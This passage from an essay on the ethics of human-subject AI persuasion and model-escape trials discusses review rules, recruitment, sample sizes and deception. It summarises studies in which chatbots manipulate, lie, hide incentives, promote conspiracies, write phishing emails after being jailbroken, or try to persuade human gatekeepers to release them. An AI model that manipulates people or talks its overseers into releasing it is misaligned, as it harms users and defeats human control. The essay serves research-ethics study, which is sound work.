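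On balance, the open version of the trial, in which the model only gives reasons, looks exempt. The version that instructs the model to manipulate should go to an IRB. US rules allow a single experienced reviewer to approve many minimal-risk studies without a meeting of the full board, which reduces the burden.

### A conspiracy study that was exempt

A committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged all four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* to be exempt under ethics review rules, including those in which models were allowed to lie while arguing for conspiracy theories.

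There is a decent case for the decision. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, had chosen the conspiracy theory themselves and were already unsure about it. The consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy went through a correction before leaving, and on average they then believed it less than at the start. Earlier research had also exposed people to such claims. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which merely asking people survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%.

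The main argument against the decision is that the study was harmless only because of the correction. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy moved at least 40 points towards it on a 100-point scale. Without a correction, that effect is hard to call benign. Yet the Common Rule exemption does not require a debriefing, and HHS guidance advises researchers only to consider one.

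The consent wording is also open to challenge, since a warning that some information "might not be accurate" is weaker than a statement that participants may be misled about the study's purpose. The committee could reply that the deception clause never applied because the models lied about the world, not about the research. That seems to be the right reading of the regulation, but it shows how narrow the clause is. A participant would presumably mind being lied to about a terrorist attack more than being misled about a research question.

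The committee's decision is defensible, but it is a poor precedent for a laboratory that does not plan an equally careful correction. Such a laboratory should ask for a full review even if someone is willing to call its study exempt.

### The psychologists' codes

Professional codes cover deception in more detail than the law does, and they apply regardless of who funds the research. Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code (2017 version) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. They may not deceive participants about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when the participant finishes and no later than the end of data collection, and must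 let participants withdraw their data.

Standard 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. If psychologists learn that a procedure has harmed someone, they must take reasonable steps to minimise the harm.

Two of these requirements cause problems in escape trials. A laboratory that tests gatekeepers over several weeks will be tempted to explain nothing until the end, so that early participants cannot warn later ones. The code permits that delay, but a gatekeeper who leaves upset needs the explanation the same day. The right to withdraw data can also make the model look less persuasive than it was, because the people most likely to use that right are those who feel foolish for having pressed the button. The laboratory should honour withdrawal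 requests and report how many there were in each group.

The British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* (2021) distinguishes incomplete disclosure from deception, especially deception that makes the study sound more harmless than it is. It also treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to object or feel discomfort or anger when they learn the truth, a useful test that the American code lacks.

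Researchers can apply the British test before a trial by describing it to people like the intended participants and asking how they would feel. There is some indirect evidence that many would not mind. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions were not significantly angrier than the others. But they read the instructions before the conversation, and someone who learns about them afterwards, having already changed their mind, may well react differently.

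The codes bind psychologists who belong to the two associations, along with others whose employers or licensing boards have adopted them. A team of machine-learning engineers at an AI company may include nobody bound by them. The team can still adopt the standards voluntarily and say so in its report, which would let outsiders check its conduct against them.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The ban has applied since February 2025. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately stayed below this threshold of harm. Most other trials will probably do the same, so they would be lawful under Article 5 whether or not they treat their participants well.

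Under Article 2, the Act also does not apply to AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Nor does it apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The second exclusion probably covers a developer that tests an unreleased model on gatekeepers in a laboratory or on a purpose-built website, but probably not one that tests it covertly on a public forum. Trials of models already on sale, which include most published persuasion trials, are harder to classify because a commercial model was not developed solely for research and has already been released. The researchers could argue that the chatbot they built around the model is a separate system that exists only for their study. If that argument failed, they could still rely on the harm threshold in Article 5.

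The Act does not require an ethics committee for an ordinary persuasion trial, so none of this replaces one. Other EU law still applies, including the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives special protection to data about political opinions and health. Persuasion trials tend to collect such data.

### Borrowing from trials that infect volunteers

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers with a pathogen under controlled conditions, usually to test a vaccine or treatment. Sen and colleagues propose that social scientists learn from the ethics of these trials. They use the term "social challenge studies" for research that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception or loss of privacy. Their examples include surveys about conspiracy theories, the University of Zurich's test on Reddit, and a 2021 study in which University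 of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system.

An escape trial fits the description well, since the laboratory exposes gatekeepers to attempted manipulation to find out whether it works. Several of the medical principles carry over with little change. Researchers should show that no safer method would answer the question, and they can support this with the evidence that simulated targets respond differently from people. They need independent review and a plan for minimising risk. They should also pay participants enough to reflect the burden, but not so much that people who need the money ignore the risks.

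The most useful idea is to control the dose. Doctors in a challenge trial give the smallest amount of pathogen that will produce a usable result, and Sen and colleagues want social scientists to apply the same principle to how often, how intensely and for how long participants are exposed to harmful content. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a systematic method for this. Some controls already exist, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points.

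The laboratory could run a few gatekeepers against a restricted model, check how they are afterwards, and remove the restrictions in stages. A safety team may fairly object that the restricted trials won't show what the model can do at full strength, but that doesn't justify starting at full strength.

Other medical safeguards work poorly in persuasion trials. A hospital can isolate an infected volunteer until the infection clears, but a participant who has picked up a false belief can pass it on the same day. Doctors can also keep a treatment ready. The nearest equivalent in a persuasion trial is a corrective debriefing, and researchers know much less about how long its effects last. Sen and colleagues add that the right to withdraw is of little use to people who do not know they are in a study.

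That last difficulty applies to covert tests on public platforms, which the authors mostly have in mind. They contrast a controlled clinic and identified volunteers with a changing platform full of anonymous users. An escape trial is much closer to the clinic. The laboratory knows who its gatekeepers are, decides how long they stay and can stop the conversation at any time, so it has no excuse for failing to offer them the chance to withdraw or to check on them afterwards.

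Screening is a problem even in the laboratory. Challenge trials usually recruit healthy young adults because they are the least likely to become seriously ill. Sen and colleagues ask what "healthy" would mean in a social study but do not answer the question. They reject the idea that certain groups are simply vulnerable, and suggest that researchers look for features of the particular study that could make it hard for someone to refuse or to cope. In an escape trial, those might include a recent bereavement, a strong fear of AI or a manager who will see the results. Excluding everyone who seems easy to persuade would protect them, but would also remove the people a dangerous model would be most likely to persuade.

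## Choosing who takes part, and how many

The laboratory with the mock button needs to know which population its gatekeepers represent before it decides whom to exclude. To learn whether its security staff would release a model, it needs participants with the same knowledge and duties, and it can exclude anyone who would never get that job. A study of what the model could do to the public needs a broad sample that includes people who are easy to persuade.

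Members of the public make poor stand-ins for staff, and it is hard to predict whether they would be easier or harder to persuade. A paid stranger has no security training and no job to lose, and so may release the model more readily. But staff work with AI systems every day and may have come to trust them. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training learned more about AI and were harder for an AI to persuade. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), which tested misleading AI explanations, people who trusted AI more beforehand also put more trust in the misleading explanations. A security engineer may well both know a lot about AI and trust it, so these two effects could work against each other.

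### Crowd workers, students and outside experts

Large persuasion trials mostly use paid crowd workers, because few other sources can supply enough people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults recruited from Prolific, a platform where adults take part in studies for money. Even Prolific can run short of participants, and it drew on its waiting list to find enough for what is evidently the same study, according to the company's own account, *How a leading AI research organization ran one of the largest AI behavioral experiments* (Denison, 2026).

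Crowd workers are under little pressure to agree, since they can close the browser and nobody they know will hear about it, but those who badly need the fee are less free to refuse. The risk to their reputation is also small. A researcher who sees only typed messages may not notice that a worker is upset, however. Crowd workers are also more used to odd requests than most of the public, because they have chosen to spend their time answering researchers' questions.

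Students are cheap to recruit and easy to reach, but they are mostly young and well educated, and they may feel pressure to take part if the lecturer recruiting them also marks their work. North Carolina Wesleyan's *Recruitment of Students and Employees as Research Participants* (2024) treats students and employees as special populations. Federal regulations do not name either group, but require extra safeguards for anyone likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Students are useful for a pilot, but in the main trial they would not represent the security staff or the public.

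Among people who don't depend on the laboratory for their pay, security engineers from other companies are the most like real guards. They are hard to recruit, however. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) lists recruitment among the obstacles to such studies because employees of frontier laboratories are in high demand. Experts who volunteer may also care about the result, as the AI-box players did. Someone who has argued in public that guards can hold out has a reason to refuse whatever the model writes, while someone who wants people to worry about AI has a reason to give in. In a small field, colleagues may also work out which participants gave in.

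### The laboratory's own staff

Employees are the best match for an escape trial, but they are also the people least free to refuse it. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* points out that US federal rules do not specifically address research on employees. Institutions have therefore written their own policies. *Employees as Research Participants*, an article in *IRB: Ethics & Human Research*, gives the basic principle that taking part, declining or withdrawing should not affect a person's hiring, promotion or performance evaluation.

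University policies limit how researchers may recruit employees as participants. The University of Utah's 2022 guidance forbids researchers to approach employees personally. They may put up posters, but may email only employees who have already agreed to receive invitations. If a study carries more than minimal risk, employees normally cannot join when the researcher is their manager or their manager's manager. The University of Virginia generally does not let researchers use their own employees as participants unless nobody can link the data to a particular person.

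The University of Nebraska Medical Center's policy *Research Involving Employees as Subjects* adds that researchers should not choose employees solely because they are convenient. A laboratory that tests its security team can meet this condition, because it wants to know how that team behaves. It would fail the condition if it filled the remaining places with accountants just because they work nearby.

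Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2025) suggests recruiting from other local businesses as well as the researcher's own, and making clear which activities are optional and which belong to the job. That distinction matters in escape trials, which staff could easily mistake for compulsory security training. The guidance also warns against paying people in company perks or branded merchandise, which may imply that the study is part of their employment.

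Even with names removed, colleagues in a team of eight can often recognise one another by the way they type, and a report that one member released the model will prompt them to guess who it was. To protect employees, an outside organisation should therefore run the sessions, keep the transcripts and give the employer only totals that cover several teams or companies. Participants can hold a private code that lets them withdraw their data later without giving a name. If the laboratory cannot arrange this, it should test other companies' staff, even though they will be a slightly worse match.

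### Who changed their minds

The four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues offer unusually detailed evidence on which members of the public an AI can persuade. They cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 adults fluent in English. The first three studies compared people's views on one of ten UK policies before and after a conversation. Their platform randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a non-political chat.

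To help the human persuaders compete with the AI, the researchers offered the stronger groups prizes of up to £1,000, let the debaters choose the issues, and paid each debater for about eight hours of preparation. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes on a 100-point scale, compared with the non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
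|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. (The last row uses the AI's result from the second study alone, so its two figures add up to slightly more than those in the other rows.) In two four-hour coaching sessions, debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

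In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the non-political chat did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

The researchers then divided the participants in the first two studies into 49 subgroups, using 14 demographic, political and psychological variables. In 45 of the subgroups, the AI had a statistically significant lead over the human persuaders, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only two of the variables reliably changed the size of the lead. It was 8.7 points among people who initially disagreed more with the position and 3.7 among those who agreed more, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move towards it. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

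The AI's lead over human persuaders is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show that nearly everyone is vulnerable to AI persuasion. Suppose human persuaders move one group by 2 points and the AI moves it by 8, while in another group the figures are 10 and 16. The AI leads by 6 points in both, but it moves the second group twice as far. An average also hides differences between individuals. An average of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved 52 and the rest didn't move.

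People in the four levels without a significant lead are not necessarily resistant either, since a subgroup can miss significance simply because it is small. The studies also don't cover people who would never sign up for such a conversation, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. A laboratory can conclude from them that choosing participants of a particular age or political outlook is unlikely to eliminate an AI's advantage, but it cannot use them to identify the individuals who need protection.

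### Screening for persuadability

Questionnaires do not reliably identify easily persuaded people either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments in which participants completed a scale designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. People with higher scores were somewhat easier to persuade in all three, but the relationship was statistically reliable only in the third experiment and in the combined data. A tendency that takes several experiments to detect is too weak to justify turning an individual away. The trait most clearly linked to being persuaded was not much enjoying effortful thinking, which is common in any public.

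Age is no better as a filter, because researchers have not agreed on whether older adults are more vulnerable to fraud (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024, *Age differences in trust and fraud*). In *When AI Persuades*, older participants and those with graduate education were less susceptible to misleading explanations. Asking people how well they understand AI may not help much, because the training in *Train Yourself as an LLM* made participants harder to persuade, but self-reported AI literacy did not explain the change.

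The laboratory should therefore screen for how badly a person could be hurt, and largely ignore how easily the model might persuade them. Changing their mind about high-speed rail does very little harm to a highly persuadable person. But someone stubborn who is in the middle of a breakdown could find half an hour with the model very distressing, even if it never changes their mind.

### Differences between countries

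Akbulut and colleagues ran their trials with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Results from India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. On public policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for an action or give up money, but the conversations and information cards less often strengthened their existing beliefs.

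Nationality may not be the whole explanation. The researchers adapted the materials to each country, so participants argued about different policies and gave up different sums. The comparisons also counted how often people changed, rather than how much more the model changed them than the cards did. And people who do paid online tasks are probably less typical of India than of Britain. Still, a company that plans to release a model in India should not rely on a trial in Britain. Similarly, it should not apply the results of an escape trial with security staff in one office to contractors on another continent.

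### Whom to leave out

Minors should not take part in an ordinary escape or persuasion trial. Researchers would normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and the US exemption for benign interventions covers only adults. Teenagers talk to chatbots, so their susceptibility matters, but it needs a separate study involving people who know how to work with teenagers.

The laboratory should also exclude people in acute distress, and a form completed weeks earlier will not identify them. Just before the session, it can ask each participant whether today is a bad day for a conversation that may put pressure on them. Anyone who says yes should be able to leave with the fee and without giving a reason. This is better than asking for a psychiatric history, which would exclude many people who are well and give the laboratory medical data it does not need.

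The third exclusion covers people who are dealing with the topic in their own lives. Someone choosing a treatment should not debate medicine with a model that has a hidden goal, and someone in debt should not discuss investments with it. This exclusion conflicts with the wish for engaged participants. In the health task by Akbulut and colleagues, participants chose the topic that concerned them most from sleep, digestion and inflammation, so that they would care about the conversation. The supplements discussed were fictitious, so participants could not buy the wrong one, but a person already in treatment for a bowel disease would still be a poor choice for the digestion task.

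Researchers can show people a list of possible topics and let them strike out any they would rather avoid. The platform then picks one of the remaining topics at random. Participants don't give their reasons or learn which side the model will take. The laboratory should report how many people it excluded and how many topics participants struck out, because if a trial loses a third of its volunteers at this stage, the remaining sample no longer represents the public.

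Broader exclusions, such as everyone over 75 or everyone with a mental illness, are more doubtful. They protect people who may find it harder to understand the consent form, to leave a conversation or to recover from it, and who gain nothing from the study. But swindlers do not leave these groups out, and if every trial does, developers will set their safeguards by the behaviour of healthy volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of attempts to exploit vulnerable populations to future work. The federal rule on vulnerable participants requires additional safeguards for them but does not require their exclusion.

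The purpose of the trial should determine who is excluded. An escape trial about security staff loses almost nothing by excluding people with dementia, because they do not guard models. A persuasion trial about the public loses more, because excluding them leaves out part of the population it studies. The first such trial should use ordinary adults, and a later, gentler one should recruit the people it left out, with someone who knows them on hand.

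### A phishing test on older volunteers

In 2025 the researchers Fred Heiding and Simon Lermen worked with the news agency Reuters to test AI-written phishing emails on older people. Heiding had earlier tried such emails on university students. He and Reuters recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. According to Reuters (2025), Harvard's ethics committee approved the study, and the volunteers were unpaid. They consented to receive several emails as part of a behavioural study on emails.

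Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that 12 of the 108 participants clicked a link, which led to a page explaining that the email was part of a study. The researchers collected no money or bank details, and several people said they were glad to have learned something. Recruiting through organisations that older people belong to was a good way to include them, although members of a computer club probably know more about email than most people their age.

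With 108 people, the 11% click rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen think the true danger is greater than this rate suggests, because people who know they are in an email study are likely to be careful. Reuters notes a bias in the other direction, since the team had picked the nine most convincing emails out of dozens, and it isn't known which effect was larger.

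For comparison, Reuters reports that employees fell for 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent them. That is a rate per email, whereas the 11% is the share of people who clicked, each of whom received up to three emails. The older volunteers clicked on 12 of 268 emails, or 4.5%. The study had no younger group and no human-written emails, so it cannot show that older people are easier to deceive or that AI made the emails more effective. It does show that some older volunteers click on such emails even after agreeing to take part in a study about email.

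The sample was also too small to compare the chatbots. Emails by Meta's model drew 8 clicks from 91 and Grok's drew 3 from 83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reuters says the study was not designed to compare them.

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency for *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* and had human callers warn 644 older adults about suspicious activity on their benefits file. The participants already belonged to a long-running study of ageing. Their average age was nearly 86, and 82 of them had dementia. The researchers did not ask for separate consent to the fake scam. Debriefing was supposed to make up for this, but the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted it.

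Including people with dementia did produce knowledge that a trial on healthy volunteers could not have. Of the 106 people who went along with the scam, 91 did not have dementia, so a study limited to healthy people would still have found most of the cases. But among those who spoke to the agency, 15 of the 19 people with dementia went along with it, compared with 91 of the 184 without. Across the whole sample the gap nearly disappeared, at 18% of people with dementia and 16% of those without, because a smaller share of the people with dementia spoke to the agency. Nineteen is a small number, but a family or a bank would want to know about the difference.

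That does not justify the method. Some of these people could not have meaningfully agreed to be frightened about their pensions, and many waited a long time for an explanation. The volunteer study, with more people and a younger comparison group, is the better model for a first test of an AI system.

### Pay and repeat participation

Fair pay covers all the time a participant gives, including the briefing, any waiting and the debriefing. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people they tried to persuade about £12 an hour. At that rate, a 30-minute session plus 20 minutes of briefing and debriefing costs £10 per gatekeeper, or £2,800 for 280 of them, before platform fees. Local wages affect how much is too much, so a sum that is modest in London may be hard to turn down elsewhere.

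People who leave early should still get the full fee, because otherwise they are staying for the money. Researchers may fear that everyone will take the cash and go. In the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, crowd workers could collect a fixed fee after two exchanges with the model, and they stayed for seven on average. A model that uses guilt and fear may drive more people away, but the laboratory would want to know that too. (A bonus for refusing to release the model changes the stakes of the game and is separate from pay for time.)

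Repeat participation saves money and recruitment effort. In their three studies of attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues collected 16,088 conversations from 4,055 people, or about four each. Each person's sessions within a study dealt with different issues, and the analysis allowed for the number of earlier conversations. The AI's lead also held in people's first sessions. The extra conversations make the averages more precise, but researchers learn less about the public from four conversations with one person than from single conversations with four people.

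An escape trial should use each gatekeeper only once, because after an honest debriefing they know what the model was trying to do and that the button does nothing. Repeat participation also concentrates the strain on the people who most need the money. The laboratory can block returning accounts, and it should ask people whether they have guarded an AI in someone else's study, since active crowd workers take part in many experiments.

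### How many people the button trial needs

The required number depends on the smallest difference that the laboratory wants to detect. Suppose it expects 5% of gatekeepers to press the button when the model only chats, and it wants to notice if the model's efforts raise this to 15%. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number in each group:

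n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

Here 0.10 is the average of the two release rates, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. The trial therefore needs about 280 people across the two groups. Some will drop out. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5% of participants after matching them with a partner, so recruiting 150 per group would be prudent.

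Smaller differences take far more people to detect. Distinguishing a 5% release rate from a 10% rate takes about 435 people per group, compared with about 50 for distinguishing 5% from 25%. Comparing two kinds of gatekeeper also takes many people. If the model raised the release rate from 5% to 15% among the public and had no effect on security staff, the laboratory would need about 210 people in each of four groups, or nearly 850 in all, to show that the two populations respond differently.

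A safety team may care more about whether anyone releases the model at all. If 200 gatekeepers face the model and none gives in, the true release rate could still be about 1.5%, because at that rate 200 refusals in a row would happen roughly one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When nobody releases the model, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of gatekeepers. At a release rate of 1.5%, a model that could try 100 gatekeepers independently would have a 78% chance of persuading at least one.

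Recruiting too few participants is an ethical fault as well as a statistical one. With 30 people per group, the button trial would have at best about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%. The 30 people exposed to the model's pressure would probably have endured it for an inconclusive result. The laboratory might also mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence that the model is safe, and then expose far more people to it.

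Recruiting too many participants is a smaller fault, but it still matters when the sessions are unpleasant. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the pool, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations per human comparison group, and did not calculate a required sample size. That is reasonable for 15 minutes of political argument. A laboratory that instructs its model to use guilt and fear should recruit only as many people as it needs to answer its question.

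Security staff are the hardest case because there may not be 280 of them. If 20 engineers take part and all refuse, the true release rate could still be as high as 14%. Laboratories could agree on one protocol and pool their results, which would also make it harder for any employer to identify its own staff. A laboratory that must work alone can still use 20 sessions to find weaknesses in its procedures, but it should not publish the result as evidence that its guards resist persuasion.

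## Deciding what to conceal

Once the laboratory with the mock button has recruited its gatekeepers, it has to decide what to hide from them. It could hide that their partner is an AI, what the AI is trying to achieve, that its claims may be false, that the stakes are invented, or that a study is taking place at all. The laboratory should have a separate reason for each concealment, because some kinds make a result much more realistic and others add almost nothing. Researchers often hide several of these things at once and defend them together as necessary to the study.

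### Who the partner is

Researchers seem to gain very little by pretending that a chatbot is a person. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 people in which a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The two versions were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.00 points on a five-point scale and a margin of error below 0.07. The conversations moved people by 0.36 points.

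The lie still did the participants some harm. The researchers had instructed the model to build rapport through vulnerability and to acknowledge people's emotions, so anyone who confided in the "human" version did so under a false impression. A Yale committee judged the research exempt from review, but given the result, later researchers have little reason to repeat the lie.

Tomaino describes studies that found people argue less with a partner they believe to be an AI. If they are right, hiding the AI's identity makes it look less persuasive than it is. Researchers who want to compare AI with human persuaders can choose not to tell participants which one they are talking to, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. In an escape trial there is no identity to hide, because the gatekeeper's job is to guard an AI.

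### What the AI is trying to achieve

Hiding the AI's goal can matter a great deal. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice revealing the goal halved the AI's effect. But the notice also revealed the instruction to conceal it, so the researchers cannot tell which disclosure reduced the effect.

A simpler warning may have a much smaller effect. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers told some participants that an AI would try to persuade them, and it then argued against a conspiracy theory. Belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points on average. The warning weakened the AI's effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. Perhaps people mind a chatbot arguing for something much less than they mind learning that someone told it to hide that it was doing so. This is only a guess, because the topics also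 differed.

Other warnings fall in between. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and this warning cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade gave some protection.

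Concealment can make the measured effect smaller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an ebook to keep with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. When participants knew about the promotion, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 40.7% when the model was instructed to hide its intent. That instruction probably made the model promote the books less forcefully.

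A laboratory can't assume that a hidden goal gives the largest effect, or that an honest briefing ruins the measurement. Hiding the goal also denies participants the chance to discount one-sided advice. That does little harm in a debate about rail fares, but much more when they plan to act on what they hear.

### False claims, invented stakes and the study itself

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructing the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. Allowing a model to lie therefore increases the danger that a trial measures, and also the false beliefs that participants may take home. Researchers must not vouch for the model's accuracy, but they can warn participants in general terms that some of its statements may be untrue. This warning probably makes the trial only slightly less realistic,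 since most people have heard that chatbots make mistakes, but it doesn't help participants pick out the false statements.

Invented stakes let researchers watch people make a decision that feels real without anyone suffering the consequences. But the participants' effort and generosity don't achieve what they intended, and they feel some embarrassment when they find out. They also learn that researchers' promises may be empty, so they may be less willing to trust the next researcher who makes one.

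Concealing the whole study, as in the Reddit test that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, also removes consent and any chance to leave. It does solve a real problem. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain said of experiments on voters that a conversation people know is part of a study is not the same as a campaign. A laboratory whose gatekeepers have signed up for a session does not need to conceal the study from them.

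### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues concealed more than most. Their nine studies covered each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. For the first group, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to pursue that goal using specific manipulative cues. For the second, they gave the model a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant, even though the researchers were misleading participants themselves. The third group did not interact with the AI and instead turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

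Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the model or reading the cards. They then had two chances to act on it, once without money and once with some or all of a bonus.

In the policy studies, participants discussed an issue such as federal funding for public broadcasters in the US or farm subsidies in India. They could sign a petition that matched their final view, and could donate part or all of a $3, £3 or ₹180 bonus to a non-profit with the same aim. The researchers led them to believe that local civic non-profits were partners in the experiment, but these non-profits did not exist. The researchers prohibited participants from leaving the browser window so that they would not look up the non-profits.

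In the finance studies, participants thought they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a steady fund and a riskier one, while the model argued for one of them. Afterwards they could ask to see a financial adviser about their own money. They could also put a further bonus of $1, £1 or ₹180 into the strategy they had chosen, and a "Historical Market Replay" would supposedly double it, halve it or leave it unchanged. Both funds were fictional, and nobody ran the replay.

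The health studies had a similar cover story about a health platform. Participants compared two supplements, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. They could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a three- to seven-day trial supply. The researchers had invented the supplements and the focus-group reviews on the cards.

At the end, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the study, then had to pass a quiz on it.

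The researchers counted how many people moved to the other side of the scale, how many moved further in the direction they already leaned, and how many took each of the two actions. The table shows where the groups differed significantly.

| Subject | Existing belief strengthened | Changed sides | Acted without money | Gave up or risked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | No difference |
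| Finance | Both AI groups above cards, explicit manipulation highest | Both AI groups above cards | No difference | Both AI groups above cards |
| Health | Covert goal alone below cards | Explicit manipulation above both others | No difference | No difference |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Explicit orders to manipulate did not make it more successful on policy, so a laboratory that only wants to measure how far a model can shift opinion on policy may not need to give them. The health results are a reason not to extend this to every subject.

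Participants changed less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and don't establish what caused what. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

### Which of the deceptions the measurement needed

Concealing the AI's goal has the best justification. The researchers wanted to know what happens to people who consult an apparently neutral AI, and telling participants its full instructions would have changed the research question. Participants could still have agreed in advance to this deception.

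The case for the invented charities is weaker, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to a real one. Inventing them was still reasonable, since three policies in three countries, with a cause on each side, would have required as many as 18 real organisations. Real donations would also have let a manipulative chatbot send participants' money to political causes. Salvi and colleagues avoided a similar problem with their ebooks by letting people revise their choice after the debriefing. Researchers could do the same with donations.

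Inventing the charities also made the experiment less realistic, because participants who doubted the chatbot could not open another tab and check, as they could at home. The same restriction applied to the card group, but the people talking with a persuasive AI may have had more to check. This was the most elaborate fiction in the policy studies, and the researchers couldn't have known beforehand that the donations would show no significant effect of the AI.

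The market replay was unnecessary. The researchers had modelled the funds on real ones, so they could have applied past returns and paid people what they won. A doubled bonus would have cost one extra dollar or pound per participant.

Economists have also measured persuasion without hiding the adviser's interest. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Another advantage of their design is that choosing the worse fund is clearly a mistake, whereas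 a participant who moves money to the riskier fund in the DeepMind task may just have decided to take more risk.

Inventing the supplements was reasonable, because a real one could have made somebody ill, or a participant might have gone on buying it. The invented reviews were meant to help the measurement but may have damaged it. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that presenting the cards as focus-group reviews made them unusually persuasive, which would have made the AI look weak by comparison.

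### An adviser with a hidden incentive

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, needed fewer invented details. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK, who each picked an everyday question to ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their background, values and personality, and rated a belief related to their question. They then received advice from GPT-4o over five to ten exchanges, rated the belief again and were fully debriefed.

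The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive in two of the six conditions, a beneficial one in two, and none in the other two. In one condition of each pair, it used the person's questionnaire answers. When it had a hidden incentive, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. A harmful incentive might be to make a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot, or to sell high-risk investments to someone who had only asked whether to invest.

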